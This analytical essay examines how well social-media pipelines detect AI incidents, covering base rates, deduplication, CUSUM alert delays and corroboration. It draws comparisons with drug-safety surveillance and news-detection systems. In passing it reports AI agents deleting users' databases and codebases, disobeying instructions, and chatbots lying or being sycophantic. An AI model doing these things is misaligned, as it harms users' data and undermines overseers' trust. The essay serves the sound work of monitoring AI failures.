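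The model rates harm separately, so a high score is not evidence of harm. Most of the harm that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found was minor or easy to undo. They report that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their cases, and attribute this to its reliance on news. That is probably part of the reason, but a case in which an agent broke a rule and nothing bad happened might not qualify for the database. With the same 698 cases, the pipeline would be less precise for a regulator looking for harmful incidents than for a researcher studying scheming.

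### What the test on 52 posts measured

To choose the scoring model, the team selected 52 posts, some showing each kind of behaviour and others that matched the search terms but showed none of it. Two expert reviewers scored every post, discussed any on which they differed by more than two points, and then averaged their scores to get a consensus. Nine language models then scored each post three times.

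The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scores. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. The reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.77 against their consensus.

The model did about as well as another expert would have, so its score doesn't show that it was better than the reviewers. An average of two reviewers is a steadier target than one reviewer, because their individual errors partly cancel out. If those errors are independent, a third reviewer of the same quality should reach about 0.76 against the average. Even this comparison may slightly overstate the model's performance, since the team picked the best of nine models on the same 52 posts that supplied the score.

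Scoring a post 5 instead of 4 also hardly affects kappa, but it moves the post past the cutoff and makes it count as an incident. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. If the model scored every post one point too high, only 182 incidents would remain after correcting the scores.

More importantly, agreement on chosen posts doesn't measure precision in the stream, where irrelevant posts are far more common. The study and its appendices give no precision, recall or lead time for the stream, and 52 posts could not have provided a useful estimate. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant and the model had rejected every one, it could still wrongly flag as many as 1 in 18 irrelevant posts, at the 95% confidence level.

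Reviewers could measure precision by reading every post the pipeline accepted, since it accepted only about six a day. A random sample of 200 accepted posts would be enough to estimate precision to within about seven percentage points.

### The arithmetic of rare reports

If *b* is the base rate, *r* is the share of genuine reports that a classifier finds, and *f* is the share of other posts that it wrongly flags, then

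precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In the funnel, 895 of 3,391,950 posts scored at least 5, which suggests a base rate of about 1 genuine report in 3,800 posts. At that rate, 3.8 million posts would contain about 1,000 genuine reports. A classifier that finds 90% of genuine reports and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other posts would find 900 of them and wrongly flag about 3,800 other posts, so about 19% of its flags would be correct. To reach 90% precision while still finding 900 genuine reports, it could wrongly flag only 100 posts, or about 1 in 38,000.

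This base rate is the pipeline's own estimate. If only half of the 895 posts were genuine reports and the pipeline had missed none, the true rate would be about 1 in 7,600. If all 895 were genuine but the pipeline had missed another 895, it would be about 1 in 1,900. The table gives the precision in each case for a classifier that finds 90% of genuine reports.

| Base rate | 1 wrong flag in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 38,000 |
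|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,900 | 32% | 83% | 95% |
| 1 in 3,800 | 19% | 70% | 90% |
| 1 in 7,600 | 11% | 54% | 82% |

The actual pipeline must have wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 posts, because that rate would have produced about 3,400 wrong flags and it accepted only 895 posts in total. But a strict pipeline can still be imprecise. If 450 of the 895 were wrong, the pipeline would have wrongly flagged only 1 in 7,500 posts, and its precision would still be only about 50%.

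Screening raises the base rate, which makes the scoring model's task easier. If screening lost no genuine reports, about 1 in 205 of the remaining posts would be genuine. A classifier with a wrong-flag rate of 1 in 1,000 would then have a precision of about 82%, and a rate of 1 in 2,000 would be enough for 90%. However, the posts that pass screening are those that most resemble real failures, so the scoring model will make more mistakes on them than on ordinary posts.

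### Why a classifier can do better on Reddit

Drug safety researchers have worked on the same problem for longer. In *Waldo*, Desai, Tiyyala and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to find Reddit posts about side effects of cannabis products. Of their 10,000 labelled posts, 335 described probable side effects. A simple model based on short word sequences classified 97.0% of the posts correctly but missed 293 of the 335. A program that never flagged anything would have classified about 96.7% correctly, so accuracy is a poor measure of performance when genuine reports are rare.

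The final model, Waldo, missed 12 posts and wrongly flagged 22 across all 10,000 labelled posts. Its training data came from the same posts, so these counts may be too favourable. In a more convincing test on other posts, Waldo flagged 28,832 of 437,132 posts from 20 cannabis forums. Annotators confirmed 215 of a random sample of 250 flagged posts, a precision of 86%.

Reports were much easier to find on the forums Waldo searched than they are on X. By Waldo's own results, roughly 1 in 17 forum posts described a side effect. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a similar advantage with *RiskNet*, a data set of AI incidents from the news. They tested their classifier on 2,000 articles about AI, of which 193 described a specific harmful or risky event. Its precision was 90% and its recall 76%. The last column of the table shows what would happen if each classifier kept the same error rates but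 faced the base rate estimated for X.

| Classifier | Base rate in its own test | Wrong flags among other items | Precision | Precision at 1 in 3,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldo | About 6% | 1.0% | 86% | 2.5% |
| RiskNet | About 10% | 0.9% | 90% | 2.2% |

The error rates would vary with the posts being screened. Waldo flagged only 0.1% of posts on a forum about investing in cannabis companies, where few people describe anything that resembles a side effect. Its wrong-flag rate there was therefore at most a tenth of its average. The search terms on X would raise the wrong-flag rate, because they select posts that combine AI with words such as "lie", "delete" and "terrifying", and even the irrelevant ones will often look like failures.

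Waldo's false alarms included symptoms that the writer had only heard about from others, and posts saying that a symptom was absent. A pipeline for detecting AI incidents would have the same problems with retold stories and with posts saying that an agent had not deleted anything this time. The side effects that Waldo missed often involved anxiety or paranoia, and a pipeline with the same weakness would miss some of the most worrying reports about chatbots.

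This is a strong argument for developers to start with their product's own forum or issue tracker. A classifier that would be useless on a broad search of X may work well on a forum or tracker where one post in 20 describes a fault.

### Does social media give earlier warning?

Precision does not measure whether correct reports arrive in time to be useful. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) tested this for 75 drugs as part of the WEB-RADR project. It compared Twitter and Facebook posts from between 2012 and 2015 with VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects.

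The researchers looked for symptoms that people mentioned unusually often with one drug. They tried simple counts and measures such as the proportional reporting ratio, which divides a symptom's share of the reports about one drug by its share of the reports about other drugs. If hair loss makes up 4% of the reports about one drug and 1% of those about others, the ratio is 4.

The researchers tested the methods on 200 validated safety signals (suspected drug-symptom links that deserve investigation) and 62 changes to US drug labels. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a method places a real link above a false one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The "index date" is the study's reference time for each link.

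| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score, safety signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Ranking score, label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Safety signals found before the index date | 16% at best | 33% |
| Label changes found before the index date | 6% at best | 27% |

Caster and colleagues found that social media did no better than guessing when used for broad statistical detection. They concluded that companies and regulators should not take effort away from other safety work to use it this way.

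The result may be partly due to old technology. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies, criticises WEB-RADR for recognising symptoms mainly by matching strings of text, a very basic method even then, which it calls a severe weakness. A current language model would recognise many more descriptions of symptoms, but it could not find reports that nobody had posted, or find late ones before they were posted.

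Social media compared poorly with VigiBase partly because doctors, patients and drug companies already had an established way to report side effects. No comparable worldwide collection exists for AI failures, so public posts could add more information about AI than they did about drugs. But developers have their own logs and may already know about many of the failures that users report.

### True reports that add no warning

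*Evaluation of Facebook and Twitter Monitoring to Detect Safety Signals* (Pierce, Bouri and colleagues, 2017) shows that a large number of relevant posts can contain little warning. The team, which included staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), chose ten safety problems the agency had recently identified. They collected 935,246 posts about the products involved, starting two years before the FDA identified each problem. A classifier flagged 98,252 of these posts as possible reports of side effects.

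In earlier tests, about half of the posts this classifier flagged were relevant to drug safety. If that rate held here, the classifier found nearly 50,000 relevant posts. Yet after three months of human review, only 13 posts seemed to concern any of the ten problems, and an independent expert found a plausible link in six. Those six concerned two problems: inflamed blood vessels in people taking the heart drug dronedarone, and burns from a flammable sunscreen spray.

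| | Dronedarone | Sunscreen spray |
|---|---|---|
| First relevant post | 5 December 2010 | 1 June 2012 |
| First report to the FDA | 7 July 2010 | 19 June 2012 |
| FDA identifies the problem | 15 April 2012 | Later in June 2012 |

The dronedarone post came five months after the first official report but 16 months before the FDA recognised the problem, so whether it was early depends on which of those dates it is compared with. One post about a rash probably would not have persuaded the agency to act, since ten official reports came before its decision.

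The sunscreen posts came 18 days before the first official report, but they described someone else's accident. Local television covered the subject on 3 June, two days after the first post, so anyone following the news would have learned of the danger almost as soon as someone reading Facebook.

Most of the other relevant posts presumably described side effects doctors already knew about. If a medicine's leaflet lists nausea, the manufacturer learns nothing new from the thousandth post about nausea, even though it is a correct detection. The same will be true of the thousandth post about a coding agent that ignored an instruction. A classifier could have 100% precision on such posts without providing any early warning.

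Other true reports are too vague. Three people posted about severe reactions to an antipsychotic drug, and one mentioned nearly going into cardiac arrest. All three posts came before the FDA identified the problem, a rare allergic syndrome, but none had enough detail to connect the reaction to it. A post saying that an agent "wiped my project" has the same weakness if it gives no product version, instruction or log.

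Posts may also describe milder cases than official reports do. Duh, Cremieux and colleagues (2016), in *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, compared patients' reviews of a cholesterol drug with reports to the FDA. Serious cases of pain made up 2.5% of the reviews and 38.2% of the official reports. If this difference carries over to AI, a pipeline that reads posts will collect many reports of irritating failures and relatively few of the worst ones.

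*The Use of Social Media*, a review of 14 studies, however, found signals in posts, mostly on specialised health forums, between three months and nine years before regulators acted. But regulators often act long after they receive the first reports, so these lead times would be shorter if measured against an earlier date. Many such studies also start with a known problem and look back for posts about it, which is much easier than recognising the right post when it appears. Still, the results suggest that specialised forums are more promising than the general stream of posts, for both timing and precision.

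Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that their method could detect AI incidents within minutes, whereas the EU's AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report serious ones. An alert may follow a post within minutes, but the post could come much later than the failure. One of the gravest cases in the study concerns an alleged link between a chatbot and a murder-suicide, which Reuters had reported from a lawsuit. By then, an alert could not have given the developer any useful lead time.

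### Merging reports of the same event

A retold story can look like a new incident, so deduplication affects false alerts as well as totals. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged their 895 posts in three stages:

1. They compared short summaries of the posts by the words they shared, giving more weight to rare words. Posts with an average similarity of at least 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1, formed a group. This left 809 groups.
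2. They merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, provided the texts were at least slightly similar. This left 690.
3. They reviewed every group with three or more posts and corrected mistakes, which raised the total to 698.

The second stage can merge reports of separate incidents. It put six posts about Claude deleting data into one group, although they came from different users and concerned different files, accounts and databases. This happened because each post was similar enough to another in the group to link them all together. In a live system, five new incidents would have been mistaken for reports of an old one. The review separated the six posts.

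But the review also separated some posts that belonged together. It counted five posts about one company's coding agent as five incidents. The study describes these as a deleted database, a later report of that deletion, a wiped codebase, a follow-up about the wipe, and a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The database deletion appears to be the one Fortune covered in July 2025, almost three months before the study period began. An alert about it in October would have been accurate but too late to be useful to the company.

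The team calls this stage a manual review but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it, so the model that scored the posts may also have checked the groups. A few miscounted stories would hardly change a total of 698, but the same mistakes could be more common among smaller groups, which this stage did not cover.

*RiskNet* had a harder version of the problem because it had to merge 264,776 news reports. For each report, the system retrieves the 150 most similar ones by full text and another 150 by extracted details such as the people involved, the AI system and the outcome. A second model then estimates whether each pair describes the same incident. On the test data, it classified 96% of all pairs correctly, but only 51% of the pairs it linked described the same incident. This is the base-rate problem again, since most pairs do not match.

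When so many links are wrong, the result depends heavily on the rule for combining them. A simple rule groups reports A, B and C if A matches B and B matches C, even if A doesn't match C. In an early experiment by Zhang and colleagues, such a rule produced one "incident" with more than 260,000 reports. They switched to a stricter rule, under which a report joins a group only if it matches every report already there. The final data set has 54,386 incidents with an average of 4.87 reports each.

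The stricter rule makes the opposite error, splitting single incidents into several groups. In the test, it divided 351 real incidents into 476 groups, or 1.36 groups per incident. If the full data set has the same error rate, its 54,386 incidents represent only about 40,000 real ones. For early warning, splitting is probably the better mistake, because a wrong merge can hide a new failure completely, while a duplicate alert wastes a few minutes of somebody's time.

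*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) automates a related task for the AI Incident Database, where editors decide by hand which incident a new report belongs to. The program turns each report's title and text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks existing incidents by how similar their numbers are. The correct incident was among the first three for 98.2% of test reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard word-matching method. Using the title alone reduced the program's result to 77.2%, which suggests that short posts would be harder to match than full articles.

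Every report in that test belonged to an incident already in the database. The program always returns a list of old incidents, even for a failure that has never happened before. A detector would need a further rule, such as treating a report as new if its similarity to the best match is below a set threshold. Deciding whether a report is new is essentially the first-story task that Petrović and colleagues applied to Twitter. Russo and colleagues did not test this, so their 98.2% shows that a program can help editors file reports but not that it can recognise a new kind of failure.

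### Did incidents really increase fivefold?

Incidents in the study rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI by 1.3. The data do not establish the OECD's claim, in its entry on the study, that chatbots "increasingly disobey instructions".

The difference between the two months is far too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. A statistical model of the daily counts gives a growth rate of about 47% a month. When the team adjusted for the volume of scheming-related and negative posts, growth remained significant but fell to the equivalent of about 27% a month. General discussion of AI therefore explains some of the rise but not all of it.

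Classification errors do not easily explain the rise either. Suppose half of the first month's 65 incidents were false, and false incidents increased in proportion to the number of posts screened. The last month would then have had about 56 false incidents and 263 real ones, an eightfold rise in real incidents. Errors could have inflated the trend only if posts the model tends to misclassify had become a larger share of those screened. This is possible because people posted more and more logs from coding agents, in which an ordinary mistake can look like disobedience.

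Greater use of agents is a more likely explanation. Companies released several new models and tools for AI agents during the study. OpenClaw, the agent framework behind some of the most widely shared cases, came out in November 2025, so it had few or no users in the first month. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in March as in October, a 4.9-fold rise in incidents would mean the failure rate per task stayed about the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate greater use from a greater tendency to scheme.

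The evidence people post may also have improved. An agent leaves a record of its commands, which is easy to photograph and is clearer evidence than a user's impression that a chatbot lied. The scoring rules give higher scores to posts with such records, so more posts could have reached a score of 5 even if the systems had behaved no worse.

Publicity could have had a similar effect. The story about deleted e-mails spread in the final month and may have prompted readers to share their own experiences. Deduplication removes copies of the story but not those posts. Retellings could also have increased, because by March there were several more months of old incidents to retell.

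Some of these explanations would be easy to test. Reviewers could judge equal samples from the first and last months, without knowing which was which, to see whether the share of genuine incidents had changed. Developers could publish the number of tasks their agents performed each month, so that the count could be converted to a rate per task. Without that number, the rise gives a regulator a reason to investigate but doesn't measure how AI behaviour has changed.

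Later figures suggest that the growth slowed. Eastern Eye (2026) reported in August that the think tank's observatory had recorded more than 1,600 loss-of-control incidents that year, or a little over 200 a month. If growth of 47% a month had continued after the study, the rate would have reached about 2,200 a month by late July. The comparison is rough because the observatory may have changed its methods. The slowdown also doesn't prove that agents became better behaved, since the software developers who posted most of the cases may have stopped finding an agent's disobedience worth a post.

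## Waiting for corroboration before raising an alert

At least 92% of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X had only one qualifying post. A pipeline that finds such a post can raise an alert immediately or wait for corroboration, meaning evidence from an independent source. For a steady flow of reports, statisticians have worked out how much each reduction in false alarms shortens the lead time, but the calculation is less helpful when a second report may never arrive.

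### How the CUSUM test works

CUSUM (cumulative sum), a well-known rule for deciding when to stop waiting, adds up the evidence over time. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Older quality-control charts raised an alarm when a single observation fell outside set limits. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, note that this older method can be very slow to detect small changes because it ignores all earlier observations.

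Suppose users normally post 2 reports an hour of a chatbot inventing sources, and a serious failure would raise this to 6. The detector keeps a score that starts at zero. At the end of each hour, it does the following:

1. It adds ln(6 ÷ 2), or 1.10, for each report that arrived.
2. It subtracts 6 − 2, or 4, for the hour that has passed.
3. If the score is now negative, it resets it to zero.
4. If the score is above a threshold, it raises an alert.

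*Sequential Change-Point Detection for Mutually Exciting Point Processes* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) uses a continuous-time version in which each report also adds the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, and passing time subtracts the difference between them. Without the reset, a quiet week could build up a large negative score that reports of a real failure would first have to cancel.

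The threshold depends on how often the recipient will accept a false alarm. If *T* is the desired average number of hours between false alarms, a threshold of ln(*T*) guarantees at least that average. For one false alarm a month, *T* is 720 and the threshold is 6.58. In this example, the failure begins at the start of the third hour.

| Hour | Reports | Change in score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
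| 1 | 3 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | +1.49 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 8 | +4.79 | 6.28 |
| 5 | 4 | +0.39 | 6.68 |

The alert comes at the end of the fifth hour, three hours after the failure began. Eight reports in one hour nearly triggered it, and a further hour with slightly more reports than normal did.

### The price of fewer false alarms

When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly

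mean delay ≈ ln(*T*) ÷ *D*

*D* is the information gained per hour, or the average amount by which the score grows in an hour once the failure has begun. Its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a rate that changes from *y* to *x*, it is *x* ln(*x*/*y*) − *x* + *y*, an expression that also appears in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026). In the example,

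*D* = 6 × ln(6 ÷ 2) − 6 + 2 ≈ 2.59

The detector needs 6.58 units of evidence and collects about 2.59 an hour, so it takes about 2.5 hours. If reports are 100 times rarer, *D* is also 100 times smaller.

| False alarms | From 2 to 6 reports an hour | From 0.02 to 0.06 reports an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | 2.5 hours | 11 days |
| One a year | 3.5 hours | 15 days |

A better algorithm would not help much. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts Gary Lorden's 1971 proof that, as false alarms become rarer, CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest any method could achieve.

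Because the delay grows with the logarithm of *T*, precision can improve with little added delay when reports are frequent. Suppose there is one real failure a month and the detector eventually catches each of them. Reducing false alarms from one a month to one a year raises precision from 50% to 92%. This delays alerts by only about an hour when reports are frequent, but by another four days for the rarer reports.

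The delays of 11 and 15 days are too long for a carefully tuned detector. At 0.02 reports an hour, only about 14 background reports arrive in a month, and chance would push the score above 6.58 less than once in six years. The developer could lower the threshold until false alarms actually came once a month. An alert would then need at least three reports, and the average delay would be about three days, or about a week if the developer allowed only one false alarm a year. The developer would still wait days for a level of precision that takes hours when reports are frequent.

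Small changes also take longer to detect. At one false alarm a month, the delay is about 8.5 hours if a failure raises the rate from 2 reports an hour to 4, and about 30 hours if it raises the rate to 3. Halme and Koivunen simulated a shift of half a standard deviation in noisy measurements and found that the delay grew linearly with ln(*T*), as the formula predicts. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms added about 18 measurements to the delay.

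The formula therefore holds for both earthquakes and AI failures, but a threshold that delays an earthquake alert by a minute or two could delay an alert about a rare AI failure by weeks.

### What the formula assumes

Like Kleinberg's burst model, the formula treats reports as independent, although one post often prompts others. Li, Xie and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting changes in dynamic events over networks*, point out that traditional detectors usually have high false alarm rates on real network data. They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of others. If every three posts about the chatbot prompt two more on average, each original report leads to three posts in total, counting itself. Two original reports an hour then become six posts an hour, which is the rise the detector is meant to detect, even though there has been no new failure.

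A detector can model how posts trigger one another, as Wang and colleagues do, but it must then estimate how strong this effect is. The strength would probably vary between AI failures, since a funny screenshot prompts more replies than a complaint about a lost file.

The formula also assumes that the normal rate is known. In its account of the classical theory, *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) treats the patterns before and after the change as known. That may be reasonable for a factory machine with years of records, but a chatbot's normal rate of complaints can change every month. If the chatbot gains users and the normal rate rises from 2 reports an hour to 3, the detector in the example will raise a false alarm every day or two instead of once a month.

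Watching many products multiplies the false alarms. A pipeline that tracks 1,000 combinations of product and failure, each with one false alarm a year, will produce nearly three false alarms a day. Reducing the total to one a month would require limiting each combination to one false alarm in 1,000 months. In the example with frequent reports, this would raise the delay from 2.5 to 5.2 hours, which is still acceptable. With the rarer reports, the delay would be about two weeks, even with the threshold tuned as above.

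### Checking Twitter against Wikipedia

A pipeline can also look for corroboration in a different source. Osborne, Petrović and colleagues (2012), in *Bieber no more*, tested whether Wikipedia page views could filter out false events detected on Twitter. They ran Petrović and colleagues' first-story detector on about 2 million tweets a day from 30 June to 24 July 2011. Keeping only stories that drew more than 30 tweets left 235 candidates, about 80% of which were spurious.

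Every hour, the system flagged any Wikipedia page whose views were more than 3.5 standard deviations above its average for the previous 48 hours. It then looked for the flagged page whose title was closest to the text of each Twitter story. A real event, such as the death of singer Amy Winehouse, should send people to a relevant page, while an advertisement should not.

Two judges labelled the top 100 stories under each of two rankings, one by number of tweets and one by closeness to a flagged Wikipedia page. The tweet ranking did better among the top ten, but the Wikipedia ranking had higher precision further down the list. Many errors remained, since the scale of the precision graph runs only from 15% to 40%. The tweet ranking put a gift card promotion first, and the Wikipedia ranking put a fan's message about the comedian Seth Meyers first, ahead of Winehouse's death.

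Waiting for corroboration from Wikipedia delayed detection by about two hours. Osborne and colleagues tried different time shifts between the two streams, and the stories matched best when Wikipedia was two hours behind. This estimate is rough because the average distance between stories and pages was 0.78 at two hours and 0.83 with no shift, a small difference compared with the spread of the distances. The team concluded that the filter may have limited use for real-time detection but that many users could accept the lag.

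An AI developer could often accept a two-hour delay, but page views measure curiosity. People would look up a chatbot after a product launch or a viral hoax, and a failure that affected one user would produce no visible rise in views. New kinds of failure may also not have a page. When Osborne and colleagues included pages with no viewing history, the number of flagged pages rose from about 4,000 an hour to 200,000, which made useful matches much harder to find.

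The two sources may not be independent, because some people visit Wikipedia after reading about an event on Twitter. A later rise in page views then partly reflects how many people read the tweets, so it shouldn't count as independent corroboration.

### Verification at Reuters

*Reuters Tracer* (Liu, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that Reuters used to find news stories on Twitter. Tracer processed about 12 million tweets a day and grouped tweets into a possible story as soon as three had similar content. It then estimated whether the story was newsworthy and whether it was true. It based the truth estimate on who had posted the information first, which web pages they cited and, once more people had responded, whether anyone was questioning or denying the story.

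Liu and colleagues compared Tracer with six major news organisations on 66 high-profile stories from December 2015 to February 2017. Tracer led by an average of 27 minutes on unexpected events and 53 minutes when the information came from a local authority or local news outlet. It was slower than the media on expected events, such as election results, because journalists were already waiting for them.

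Those lead times come only from stories that proved important, so they leave out false alerts. The precision figures come from other samples and can't be combined with the lead times to give precision at a fixed lead time. Tracer's early ratings were less accurate. Before any news agency had reported a story, 58% of the stories Tracer rated as major news deserved the rating, and it found 52% of the stories that deserved it. On the full sample, the figures were 67% and 59%.

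Waiting for more tweets did little to increase the share of true stories among those that passed Tracer's truth check. Reviewers checked 100 stories that Tracer considered partly newsworthy and found that 91% were true. Among those that also passed the truth check, 96% were true when only three tweets were available and 97% when there were 30. The check at three tweets had already removed more than half of the false stories in this group. For fully newsworthy stories, 99% of the sample was true before the check, which left almost no room for improvement.

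This result depends on how few of the newsworthy stories were false. A pipeline for AI failures may start with much less reliable reports and so gain more from waiting for corroboration. But its posts may attract fewer knowledgeable replies. Thousands of people can say whether there has been an explosion at an airport, whereas most replies to a post about a deleted database come from people who weren't there.

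Verification delayed Tracer's report of the Las Vegas mass shooting in October 2017 by 17 minutes. Tracer formed a story from a witness's tweet at 1:22 a.m., but its truth score was too low for Reuters' automated disaster feed, which published the story at 1:39. Reuters' own alert followed at 1:49, so the delay cut Tracer's lead from 27 minutes to 10. After an attack in New York the same month, the score was high enough within three minutes. When a car bomb killed the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia, the first version of the story already scored high enough, and the feed published it almost an hour before Reuters' own alert.

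Reuters could set different delays for different users. Its journalists could see unverified stories and check them, while customers of the disaster feed got only verified stories. The journalists had telephones, sources and colleagues near the event, so they could use an uncertain early tip in a way most customers could not.

### Forecasting unrest is a different task

EMBERS, a system that forecasts protests and strikes in ten Latin American countries, had much longer lead times than Tracer. It has sent warnings to IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, since November 2012. Each warning gives a date, a place, a reason, the group expected to protest and a probability. Analysts at the research organisation MITRE check the warnings against protests reported in newspapers.

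*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reports a precision of 69%, a recall of 82% and an average lead time of 8.9 days in one month's evaluation. The warnings scored 3.11 out of 4 for quality, with up to one point each for the right date, place, reason and group. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) gives later results.

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
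|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lead time | 3.9 days | 7.5 days | 9.8 days |
| Precision | 59% | 94% | 87% |
| Recall | 80% | 65% | 79% |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In EMBERS, precision and recall moved in opposite directions from one evaluation to the next. The team could tune this trade-off by suppressing warnings that a model predicted would be poor. But lead time and precision both rose between months 12 and 24, so EMBERS did not have to give up lead time to gain precision.

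This was possible because many protests are planned. Unions and political parties announce a date and place, sometimes weeks ahead, and one of EMBERS's models searches news and social media for such announcements. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that quality fell at first as lead time grew, but improved again at long lead times, because sources such as Facebook event pages gave good information well in advance. AI incidents such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice have no such announcements to search for.

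Some of the lead time also came from protests recurring regularly. A simple model in EMBERS used only the kinds of protest that had recurred over the past three months, and issued its warnings two weeks ahead. Its quality score in one month was 3.0, close to the whole system's 3.11. A similar model could predict that users of a popular coding agent will lose some files in the next two weeks. The prediction would probably be right, but it wouldn't help the developer work out which failure to fix.

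EMBERS measures lead time from its warning to the newspaper report of a protest, not to the protest itself. If a protest takes place on Monday, EMBERS sends its warning on Tuesday and a newspaper covers the protest on Wednesday, the lead time is one day, even though the warning came after the protest. The published average lead time therefore combines forecasts with detections of events that had already happened.

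EMBERS did less well on protests that began spontaneously. When a rise in bus fares set off mass demonstrations in Brazil in June 2013, it missed the start but then forecast their growth. Muthiah and colleagues explain that such protests have known causes but unpredictable timing, and that it is hard to tell which events will trigger them. AI failures resemble the start of these demonstrations more than a planned strike. The people running a pipeline may know that a model is unreliable, but they can usually detect a particular failure only after it has begun.

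Muthiah and colleagues also compared the full EMBERS system with versions that used only some of its sources. With social media alone, the average lead time was 55% shorter and recall was 14% lower. With news, blogs and other sources but no social media, lead time was 30% longer, but recall was 33% lower. Social media therefore helped EMBERS find more protests, but its long lead times came from other sources. An AI incident detector that reads ordinary users' posts is most like the social media part of EMBERS, which gave the shortest warnings.

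### When a second user may never post

A second user's report seems the most natural corroboration for an AI failure. Its value as evidence depends on how much more likely it is to appear if the first report is true than if it is false. Suppose the pipeline assigns a first report a 65% chance of being genuine, then waits a week for another. The table uses invented figures for two kinds of failure.

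| | Chance of a second report if the first is genuine | Chance if it is not | Probability after a second report | Probability after a week without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared failure | 90% | 10% | 94% | 17% |
| Isolated failure | 5% | 1% | 90% | 64% |

If a developer waits a week after the first report of a shared failure, a second report nearly confirms the first, and the absence of one makes the first doubtful. A second report of an isolated failure would also be valuable, but the chance of getting one within the week is less than 4%. If none arrives, the probability that the first report is correct falls only from 65% to 64%.

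Requiring two reports would work reasonably well for faulty updates but would discard most reports of isolated failures, including true ones. With an earthquake, though, a lack of other reports from nearby would be evidence against the first report.

The second report must also come from someone who experienced the failure. EMBERS required 20 retweets before it used a tweet announcing a protest. That threshold makes sense for protests because an announcement that nobody passes on is unlikely to draw a crowd. But when 20 people share a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, it shows only that they found it interesting.

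### Reproducing the failure

An outsider can also enter the same prompt and see whether the model fails again, which may take only a minute. If it does, that is good evidence that the failure can happen. A correct answer is much weaker evidence that the reported failure did not happen, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt.

If an agent ignores an instruction in one run out of ten, ten attempts will miss the failure 35% of the time, and 30 attempts will miss it 4% of the time. But if the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, 30 attempts will miss the failure 97% of the time. That failure could still be serious, because if a million people made the same request, about 1,000 of them would encounter it.

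A tester trying to reproduce a reported incident may not have the same system as the person who reported it. A chatbot's answer can depend on earlier messages, uploaded files, saved memories and the user's settings, and a screenshot shows few of these. An agent's behaviour also depends on the folders and programs it can reach. To reproduce the deletion of a database, a tester first has to build a similar test database.

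Other users can try to reproduce a reported behavior only until the model is updated. After OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, a user who repeated an old prompt in ChatGPT reached a different model. The faults in Claude that August were difficult to reproduce even while they lasted, because one of them sent only some requests to the wrong servers, and the same prompt sent again could easily have gone to the right one.

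Besides reducing lead time, waiting can therefore destroy the evidence. An outsider who wants to reproduce a failure should try as soon as the post appears and record the time, the product version and every attempt, including those in which nothing went wrong. If the pipeline raises an alert only after a successful reproduction, it will also favour consistent failures, such as a wrong answer about one medicine, over intermittent ones, however harmful the intermittent ones are.

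### Shared conversations and server logs

A link to a shared conversation can corroborate a post immediately, because the user may include it in the post itself. It is harder to forge than a screenshot because the developer's own website displays the text. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accepted either kind of evidence, but a pipeline could reasonably give links more weight. However, the shared conversation may leave out custom instructions or uploaded files, and it shows what the chatbot wrote but not whether anybody acted on it.

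A developer can learn more from its server logs. If a post contains a conversation link, or the user supplies an account name and time, an engineer may be able to find the exchange within minutes and see which model version produced it, what instructions the model received and which commands it ran. The engineer can then search other conversations for the same error and estimate how many people it has affected. An outsider might not be able to make that estimate even after months of reading posts.

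Logs can also supply evidence much faster than posts. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the delay formula to a signal that accompanies each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes. It estimates that once the model starts to make something up, each token supplies about 3.5 units of evidence. Even the best detector would need about 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per 100 tokens, and about four at one per million. Real detectors will be slower than these theoretical minimums, but somebody reading public posts might need days to collect as much evidence.

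These advantages depend on the developer having the right logs and knowing where to look. Some business customers don't let the developer keep their conversations, and a model that people download and run on their own computers sends it no logs. Even a developer with complete records can miss a failure. Anthropic had the transcript of its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police for 72 days before discovering it. A public post is most useful when the developer has the records but hasn't found the failure, because an engineer can use the post to work out which of millions of conversations to open.

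A single uncorroborated post may be worth an immediate alert for a developer that can check its logs. If the check takes ten minutes, waiting a week for a second user to report the problem makes little sense. A regulator or journalist usually can't see the logs and has to ask the developer, which may be slow to answer or reluctant to confirm its own failure.

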